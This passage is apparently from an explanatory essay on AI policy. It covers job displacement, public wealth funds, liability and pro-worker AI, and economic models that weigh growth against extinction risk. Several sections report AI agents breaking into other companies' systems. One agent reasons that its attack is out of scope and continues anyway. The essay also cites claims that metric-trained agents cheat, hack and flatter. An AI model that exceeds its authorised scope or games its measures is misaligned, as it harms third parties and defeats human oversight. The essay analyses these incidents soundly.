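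Amodei accepts that labour markets adjusted to past technology. In his account, machines first helped farmers with parts of the job. Even when machines did 90% of the work, a farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and wages rose. (This keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much.) Farm employment collapsed once machines did nearly everything, but by then factories needed people with similar abilities.

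He would bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat. His best-known reasons are that AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies and covers so much of human thinking that it will also be good at the new jobs. He adds that AI developers look for whatever their models do badly and train the next ones on it, so the 10% left to people keeps shrinking. Image models, for example, used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and users wrongly took this for a permanent limit. He also sees AI going from mediocre to very strong in one kind of work after another. It may therefore displace less able people in every profession rather than everyone in one, and retraining would do little for them.

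Sceptics reply that companies adopt new technology slowly. Amodei agrees that some will take years, so he estimates that AI will take one to five years to displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs, even though he expects AI that could do most jobs to exist well before the end of that period. Some suggest that people will move into physical work, but he answers that AI will speed up robotics. He is less sure about jobs where customers prefer a person, but doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

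Current employment figures can't settle this, because the modest effects R Street reports are roughly what both sides expected. Amodei wrote in January that AI probably wasn't displacing jobs yet. A better test would be whether people who lose work in occupations exposed to AI find similar pay elsewhere, and how long it takes them. If most do, compensation can be small and temporary. If Amodei is right, compensation may have to support much of the population indefinitely, and licensing reform won't help people who have no other occupation to enter.

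### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI thinks markets alone usually work well but will not be enough this time. Eleven of its twenty ideas concern the economy. Governments would rely more on taxing capital as wages bring in less tax revenue. According to The Decoder, the recommendations include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. Cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption passed a set threshold, so displaced workers would not have to wait for a new law.

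The public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the top 10% of Americans own 93% of all equities, so most people gain little when AI companies rise in value.

OpenAI leaves open how the fund would be financed. Gardels suggests a tax that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed earlier. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chipmakers and related firms being worth about $30 trillion in total. A 22% stake would then be worth nearly $7 trillion, and a 5% return would pay each of 340 million Americans about $1,000 a year.

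Sanders wants to reach the same point at once. According to Tom's Hardware, his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies for a fund that his office values at $7 trillion, enough to pay a yearly dividend of $1,000 per person. Either dividend comes to about 1% of today's US output, compared with 52% for the transfer calculated above. Altman's tax would raise more because it would also cover large companies outside AI, but these funds could only supplement wages, not replace them.

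The version closest to adoption is smaller still. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake, hoping other laboratories would do the same. The talks were very preliminary. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's valuation as $850 billion, which would make the stake worth a one-time sum of about $125 per American. Stan adds that no legal mechanism for such a scheme exists.

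Public shareholdings could also make AI harder to control. Axios observes that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, similarly objects that the wealth fund would tie social programmes to the industry's success. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would have less of this problem, and OpenAI proposes diversified investments.

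These proposals are far from becoming law. OpenAI describes its ideas as early and exploratory. In August it announced $1 million in grants to 14 outside projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One is a Tax Foundation study of how AI could change the sources of public revenue. The results are due in 2027.

### Washington's answer to the slowdown call

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the administration replied within two days that safety was the companies' job. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) collects the responses. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Trump said whoever wins AI wins. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the administration was studying a kill switch but would prefer the private sector to run any slowdown.

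Johnson opposed a moratorium, mainly because he thought it would give up America's edge over China. He said AI companies "can self-regulate", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), but he also saw a need for independent auditors and transparency. Fellow Republican Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, also ruled out a moratorium but wanted the federal government to play a much bigger role.

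Sacks gave the clearest explanation of why companies would keep AI safe without an approval regime. In a Bloomberg interview summarised in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report, he agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies are liable for their products and could face civil or criminal cases. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to decide how fast AI development may go. Sacks objected to Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver because he thought companies had a basic duty to make AI safe and should not ask for anything in return. He would accept some narrow rules on transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent.

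Liability works well for ordinary harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $850 billion ran a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss would be at most $8.5 billion. It would have less than a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Incentives also don't guarantee competence. OpenAI had every reason to stop its agents from breaking into other companies in July, but it took nearly two weeks to notice the break-ins.

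On 29 September Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The same day he signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each company would set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows for the steps to become law later. Amodei signed, but said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

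Congress was meanwhile working on a much smaller form of compensation, the Ratepayer Protection Act. A House committee had approved it by 52 votes to 0, and Johnson's leadership scheduled it for a floor vote in the week after Amodei's call. Saunders explains that it would require many state regulators to consider making large new data centres pay the full cost of the power infrastructure built for them, so that other customers don't have to, but the regulators could still decide against it.

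### What the case assumes

The arithmetic assumes that governments can tax the gains. If competition drives down the price of AI, much of the benefit will reach people as cheaper services, which helps them but leaves little profit to tax. Companies may also move profits abroad. A government can afford to collect a smaller share of output under fast growth, because at 10% growth it needs only 9.4% of output to match what 20% would raise at 2% growth. If it collects less than that, the people it means to compensate will get a smaller transfer than under slow growth, and they may also have lost their wages.

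Redistribution also depends on governments choosing to tax. Amodei tells billionaires that they should support a well-designed tax because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". But the owners in the table above would have a great deal of money to fight either kind, and companies don't always support their own ideas once a legislature takes them up. Salvaggio recalls that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill with outside audits and incident reporting much like those OpenAI now recommends. A government that took shares in the companies early wouldn't have to win a fight over taxes after they had become much richer, though a later government could still sell the shares.

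Finally, people must still control AI when the gains arrive. A legislature that taxes too little can raise the rate a few years later, but it cannot decide who receives the wealth if nobody can direct the systems that produce it. Nine of the twenty ideas in OpenAI's paper concern safety and accountability, including audits of the most dangerous models and plans for containing systems that escape control. Altman also backed Amodei's call in September.

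## The case for changing what AI is built for and who controls it

People who want to slow AI down and people who want to redistribute its profits mostly expect AI to replace a great deal of human work, so they propose delaying that change or compensating the workers it affects. Another group thinks they accept this outcome too readily. It argues that companies are choosing to build AI that replaces workers, and could instead build AI that makes workers more valuable. Fewer people would then need compensation, and more would be in a position to notice when a system went wrong.

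Members of this group disagree about who should make the decisions about AI. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, wants to steer the technology towards assisting workers. Others worry more about a few companies or officials controlling AI, and would rather spread it widely and strengthen the institutions that must adapt to it. The group cares more about what AI is built for and who controls it than about how fast it advances, but pace still matters to them. The Logic's *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects* quotes Acemoglu as saying that slow gains are good news for anyone who wants to regulate AI. If companies achieved AGI, he expected "goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs".

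### Automation and new tasks

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair. The Assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft.

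Each tool keeps a person at work, at least for now. But an airline with the Automator needs workers only for their eyes and hands, so it has no reason to keep paying for expertise. (The median American aircraft mechanic earned $79,000 in 2024.) Liftoff creates demand for skills that hardly anyone has yet. The Assistant falls in between, because it makes mechanics better at their jobs but also lets novices compete for work that only veterans could do before.

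The economists sort technologies into five kinds. Only one is clearly good for workers.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper | No direct effect | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A better model of the same stripper | No direct effect | Little change |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
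| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter, which lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a lab test | Rises for some workers, falls for others | Could go either way |
| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Rises | Rises |

The labour share in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, although automation alone should have been reducing it since the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and his co-authors attribute the rise mainly to new tasks for workers, and cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

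However, new tasks can arrive late or go to other workers. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, well before railways and offices offered better work. After 1980, automation in America mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that they weren't qualified for. Steering AI towards creating new tasks would therefore help displaced workers only if they could do those tasks.

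Acemoglu and his co-authors think several things discourage the development of AI tools that make workers more productive. Workers whose knowledge a firm depends on can demand higher pay, so managers may automate their tasks to capture more of the profit, even if total output falls. Developers build what those managers will buy, and many AI researchers see a machine that outthinks people at everything as their field's highest goal.

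The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Alan Turing had proposed that a machine would pass as intelligent if a judge could not tell its conversation from a person's. Brynjolfsson argued that researchers who aim at imitation end up making substitutes for people. In the trap he describes, workers lose bargaining power, and the owners who gain it have little reason to change course. In slides on Microsoft's website (2024), the economist Avi Goldfarb quotes a proposal to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for AI-powered systems that exceed what people could do alone. That standard may be too loose, because a system that designed drugs no chemist could have found would meet it without needing any chemists.

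### Can anyone tell the difference in advance?

In *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a tool's effect on jobs depends on the economy around it. Suppose a tool doubles what each worker produces and halves the product's price. The industry then needs only 55% of its old workforce if customers buy 10% more, but 125% if they buy 150% more.

His examples suggest that a tool's design is a poor guide to its effect on jobs. Fertiliser made farmers more productive without taking over their tasks, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms needed fewer workers. Cash machines did part of a bank teller's job but helped tellers by increasing demand for branches. Nobody designed the iPhone to replace tellers, but it made mobile banking possible, which drew customers away from branches and reduced the need for tellers.

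Automation can also help workers outside the occupation it affects, as Goldfarb, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans have argued. Ride-hailing apps, for example, removed the need for drivers to know a city's streets. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 170% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. They don't count this as pro-worker, because it devalued drivers' expertise, but many of the new drivers presumably preferred driving to their other options.

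A partial answer is to forecast a tool's market effects instead of labelling it. In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) proposed estimating how much labour demand a system would create and displace, including the demand created as society grows richer. Such a forecast could have predicted the fertiliser problem, since economists know roughly how demand for food responds to price, but it would probably have missed the iPhone.

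The evidence from existing tools is limited. Acemoglu (2026), in *Not All Is Well with AI*, cites an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with an AI assistant, but faster work on the same tasks is labour-augmenting at best. Of the five pro-worker tools he describes with Autor and Johnson, one for teachers does not exist yet. Another, for electrical engineers, reportedly halved the time they spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on wages. The best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform, which added a tool that converts speech to text and back so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. Their customer ratings had been lower than other couriers' but rose to the same level, and their performance became better than other couriers'. The tool helped these couriers, but it opened existing work to more people rather than creating a new kind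 of work.

The three economists propose nine policies. They begin with health care and education because the government pays for so much of both. Public insurance covers 43% of US health spending, and public money pays for 92% of schooling through high school. Subsidies and penalties under a 2009 law raised the share of hospitals using electronic health records from about 10% to nearly 100% in under a decade. The government could similarly pay nurse practitioners for care they give with AI support. It would need its own AI experts to do this well.

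Tadepalli accepts policies that change employers' incentives, such as equal tax treatment for hiring people and buying software, but considers them a form of redistribution. But if the tax code favours software over staff, correcting it does more than redistribute. It also changes which tools firms buy, and no official has to certify a tool as pro-worker. His objection applies more to research grants and prizes for pro-worker AI, because somebody has to decide what qualifies. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack in *The Economist*, but also criticises Acemoglu's proposals as too vague.

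### Who decides how a tool gets used

Two examples in the economists' paper suggest that ownership may matter more than design. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It explains how to remove a grease stain, for instance, and uses a camera to check the result. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The economists guess that the tools use similar technology and differ in the intention behind them. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

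This fits the argument Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer make in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024). They blame decades of slow wage growth on policy choices that weakened workers against employers, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They think technology had little to do with it, and that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. A union that could veto constant monitoring would keep a tool like Empowerment Companion from becoming one like Flex, whatever its designers intended.

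Acemoglu gives technology a larger role. Labour's share of the value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016, which he and his co-authors associate with automation. The two explanations overlap, since employers can automate to weaken unions. But they differ if AI can do nearly the whole job, because bargaining power can help workers stop an employer from misusing a tool, but it helps them much less when the employer no longer needs them.

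### Distorted intelligence

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Acemoglu (2026) extended his argument from jobs to control. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He blames reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for scoring well on a measure such as completed tasks or user approval. Any such measure only approximates what people want, so a model that pursues it relentlessly may learn to cheat on the task or flatter the user.

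He suspects that general-purpose models make this worse. When a company trains a model for coding or legal work, it adjusts the parameters of the whole model, so a gain in one area may distort behaviour in another. He calls the result "distorted intelligence", but grants that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. He proposes simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains. Narrow models would also fit his argument about jobs, since they leave the rest of the work to people.

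In October Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects seven questions with his replies. Acemoglu first asked whether the problem was superintelligence or distorted intelligence, and Gans replied that it could be both. Safety researchers have long worried about a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

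Gans has the stronger argument here. Acemoglu's diagnosis explains why agents misbehave, but it gives no reason to expect them to stay weak. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled doesn't settle whether they will, because it covers well-specified tasks, where a model trained on narrow measures should do best. But training on narrow measures would do more damage in a more capable system, so capability would still matter even if the measures improved.

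Acemoglu and Gans agree more about whose goals AI serves. Acemoglu points out that AI leaders have different interests from American workers and people in poorer countries. Gans says that a person always chooses the objective in machine learning, so the preferences of people in AI laboratories reach everyone who uses the product, sometimes unnoticed. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its AI without a public convention. Acemoglu argues that if AI is even half as important as its makers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction, and that leaving it to experts could be dangerous.

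Gans objects most to confining AI to safe domains. He thinks most current uses would never have appeared under such a rule, and that it would leave experimentation to a few. He admits to a bias, because his own startup would probably fail a strict safety test. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies have learned to do with people's own distortions. That works for mistakes that people notice early and can undo, but it is less reassuring for systems that run in thousands of copies, given that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents had done.

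### When a human reviewer helps

AI that needs people to run it could reduce the risks of both job loss and loss of control. A company that can't run its systems without skilled staff has to keep employing them, and those staff can catch errors and refuse to go along with bad decisions. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) proposes "white box agents", which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people can intervene partway through a task.

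If coding agents produced only finished programs in machine code, programmers couldn't read or correct the work, and the agents would replace them. Real coding agents write source code that programmers can work on, because open-source projects left a public record of how people build software step by step. Law and medicine have no comparable record. Companies are now collecting such data, often to automate the work, but it could also train agents that work with people.

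Visible steps help only if someone reads them in time. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued anyway, giving the reason as "task impossible, peers doing it".

A law can require a person to approve AI decisions, as California's does for some health insurance decisions. Whether this protects anything depends on what the person does. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a day. Without AI, each claim takes a caseworker 24 minutes, so the office employs 50. If AI drafts every decision and a caseworker only has to sign it, one person can sign all 1,000 in an eight-hour day, spending about 29 seconds on each. The office has then obeyed the law and cut 49 jobs, and the remaining caseworker has no time to find a subtle mistake. If the law required six minutes per claim, the office would need 13 caseworkers.

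Something close to the 29-second version already exists. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using an automated system, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

More time would not fix automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's might help, but it gives up much of the time the AI saves.

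Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. *Knowledge Collapse*, by Chavez Calva, summarises a theoretical model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In the model, AI improves individual decisions but discourages the human effort that maintains a society's shared knowledge, until people can no longer question the AI's answers. Where AI is already more reliable than its reviewers, a rule giving them real power to overrule it could save jobs but make decisions worse.

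### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations take time to change. They favoured resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage no matter who has the technology, over restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They argued that such restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few organisations that may fail. They also expected a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, so they too linked jobs to control.

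After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still testing a model, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still see the incidents mainly as security failures, and say that known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and would put extra money into control (limiting what an agent can do even if its goals are wrong) before alignment. They also suggest standards for how AI companies run themselves, as a way to manage the pace of frontier AI development.

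Their general policy is to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. But if AI spreads widely, attackers may get a capability before the defences are ready. Krugman (2026), in *Hack Apocalypse Now*, quotes a Reuters report from October about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The flaws had existed for years before someone found them using AI. Developers released fixes, but government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline while their operators rushed to update, and technology companies warned that some hackers were already exploiting the flaws.

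Supporters of wide access can point out that AI helped find the flaws and that the fixes will last. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think AI may soon favour attackers, and call for urgent action to help defenders. Resilience is most plausible for software, where one fix protects everyone who installs it. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes much longer, so the case for restricting a model that could help design one is much stronger. Wide access is also hard to reverse, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

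### Local institutions

Roger Myerson (2026), another Nobel-winning economist, divides workers into two groups in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*: networkers, who could work from home over the internet during the pandemic, and caretakers, who had to be physically present. Motors replaced muscle, and electric circuits carried information quickly over long distances, which made human judgment more useful. Large organisations hired many more networkers, and Myerson thinks the educated middle class that grew up around this work may have helped democracy spread.

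AI could reverse this, because in principle developers can train it to do any job that consists of receiving and sending digital information, so corporations and government departments would need fewer administrators. Myerson fears that fewer people will control larger organisations, which could undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. In earlier work he argued that elected local governments let new leaders prove themselves and then challenge national ones. Local governments would also be close to the caretaking work that AI is slowest to take over. But a town council has no obvious way to check a company or a national government that runs on AI, so strong local politics could at most supply challengers to those in power.

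Myerson is less hopeful than Acemoglu about redesigning the technology. He expects AI generally to substitute for human intelligence, so people will have less reason to pay for their own education. Firms may also prefer to invest in machines, because trained employees can ask for higher wages. He suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, particularly in places where so many jobs disappear that children grow up without seeing adults at work.

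### Where steering and spreading conflict

Teddy Tawil, of the Carnegie Endowment, groups Acemoglu with Narayanan and Kapoor as "the Patient" in the debate over AI and jobs, but their policies can conflict. To keep AI inside approved domains, as Acemoglu suggests, a government would have to control who can get a general-purpose model and what they do with it. Supporters of wide access want nobody to have that kind of power. But if anyone can download and modify a capable model, an employer can turn it into the Automator as easily as the Assistant.

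The conflict is much smaller for public purchasing, taxes and labour law. A hospital can buy tools that support its nurses, and a union can bargain over monitoring, whether the underlying model is open or closed. These measures do little to stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers, so a government that chose them would still need separate rules to address loss of control.

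## How much growth is worth giving up for safety

People on every side of the argument about the pace of AI development agree that growth is valuable and that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe, but this doesn't settle how much growth a government should give up to avoid that catastrophe. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth.

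### Jones's stopping rule

Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. People decide in advance how many years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if people survive, consumption stays at the higher level permanently. He tries annual risks of 1% and 2%, and admits that both values are "completely made up".

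Comparing riches with survival takes a utility function, which turns consumption into a measure of how well off people are. Jones uses a standard one, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's:

u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is above 1

Death counts as zero utility. The curvature, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and no amount of consumption can raise utility above ū.

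The constant ū reflects how good it is to be alive at all, and Jones calculates it from the value of a life used in American policy. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times that. This makes ū equal to 6 with logarithmic utility and 7 at γ = 2.

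Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by the growth rate, g. The cost is the yearly chance of extinction, δ, times the value of a year of life, v(c), which Jones measures in years of consumption. People should therefore keep going as long as

δ × v(c) < g

and stop when v(c) reaches g/δ. With 10% growth and a 1% danger, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. It starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar.

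How long v(c) takes to rise from six to ten depends on the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, so consumption has to grow by only 57%.

| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when people stop (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
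| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is only five. A year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption, so nobody should switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of the utility function.

Economists mostly use a γ above 1, which favours the cautious rows. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly found that when γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk of extinction however fast AI makes the economy grow. When γ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends heavily on growth.

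Jones's first model also makes AI look better than it should, because the economy doesn't grow at all once people switch the AI off. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In the case that changes most, the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. He also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly danger from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause pays off only when utility has little curvature and, in addition, people either care a lot about the future or get the larger safety gain. (Houlden later found an error in a related calculation of the best length of pause. The corrected code favours pausing in some cases where the original did not.)

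### When AI also extends life

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction, which people either accept or refuse. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite (a singularity). The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
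|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the extinction risk worth accepting by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value as people get richer.

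Most of the 29% comes from the lower death rate. The model discounts the future by 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for ordinary deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A 25% chance of extinction would cancel that gain, and faster growth accounts for the remaining four percentage points.

So for anyone with a γ of 2 or more, the best argument for taking a large risk with AI is that it could bring medical advances that lengthen lives, and higher income adds little to that argument. The argument requires the medical advances and the danger to come from the same systems, so it is weaker if narrow drug-design tools could deliver much of the gain in life expectancy.

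### What safety spending buys

In those models nobody can make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to reduce the danger. He again starts from a life worth $10 million:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000

At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger arises within the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. The calculation counts only the value people place on their own survival, and none for future generations.

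The $100,000 is a price for removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do, so Jones has to assume how well spending works. His baseline assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

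He also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best budget was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of them. It was zero in 33%, typically because the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it.

The baseline result seems inconsistent with the $10 million value of life it starts from. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000. The mismatch probably arises because the model treats ten years of income as one unit but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so life counts for about ten times too much. With matching units, the best selfish budget in the baseline is zero. Adding one future generation, which Jones does by tripling the value of survival, raises it to a little under 3% of GDP. The same problem affects the simulations in this March 2025 version, so the finding that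 most scenarios justify spending at least 1% is weaker than it appears.

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of extinction is still worth $100,000 per person. Spending 1% of GDP a year on safety for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. It could easily do so if there are effective precautions that companies have skipped, but probably wouldn't if the money mostly raised the pay of the same few researchers.

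Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Gan works out what this means for a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly danger and to delay AI by no more than a year. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times over the cap, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power went into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 months.

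Development takes 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. One policy, which puts safety research first and then follows the usual development path, works at productivity close to this limit. Even at the lowest productivity at which it works, it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' AI services. At the assumed productivity, they lose 4.1% under the version with the smallest loss. That is a modest loss for such a large reduction in risk, but both figures depend on the project's guesses about the danger and how quickly research reduces it.

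### Going slowly when harm is permanent

Households in Jones's model decide only once, but a government can let AI spread slowly and speed up if nothing goes wrong. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some sectors cannot switch back. The paper's examples of harm are mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks, so the model treats job loss and AI misuse as the same kind of damage.

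Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. In one numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors using it would then be stuck with damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is harmful would have fallen to about 8%.

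If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, the best plan spreads it to every sector over about 40 years, compared with almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower for the better technology because a more capable system does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, adoption should instead be faster for the better technology.

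The household in this model is risk-neutral, so it values every extra dollar equally. All its caution therefore comes from the chance of getting stuck. Jones's case for going slowly depends heavily on a different factor, the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra dollars lose value as people get richer. But the model works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example, so it can't be used to work out how fast to adopt AI that brings growth of 10% or more.

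Companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this if the rate matched the danger in each sector. A government that couldn't set so many rates could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen, and let the others adopt it. Such a rule would slow adoption but would not limit the training of AI models.

In this model, society can learn by waiting because a disaster would become apparent just as soon with few users as with many. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) also allows for learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by developing it or using it more widely. OpenAI, for example, learned that its agents could break into other companies only because it had built them and put them to work. If most dangers are discovered this way, society would learn little from a long wait. Acemoglu and Lensman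 acknowledge this possibility and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors first could be worthwhile.

### Who gets the growth

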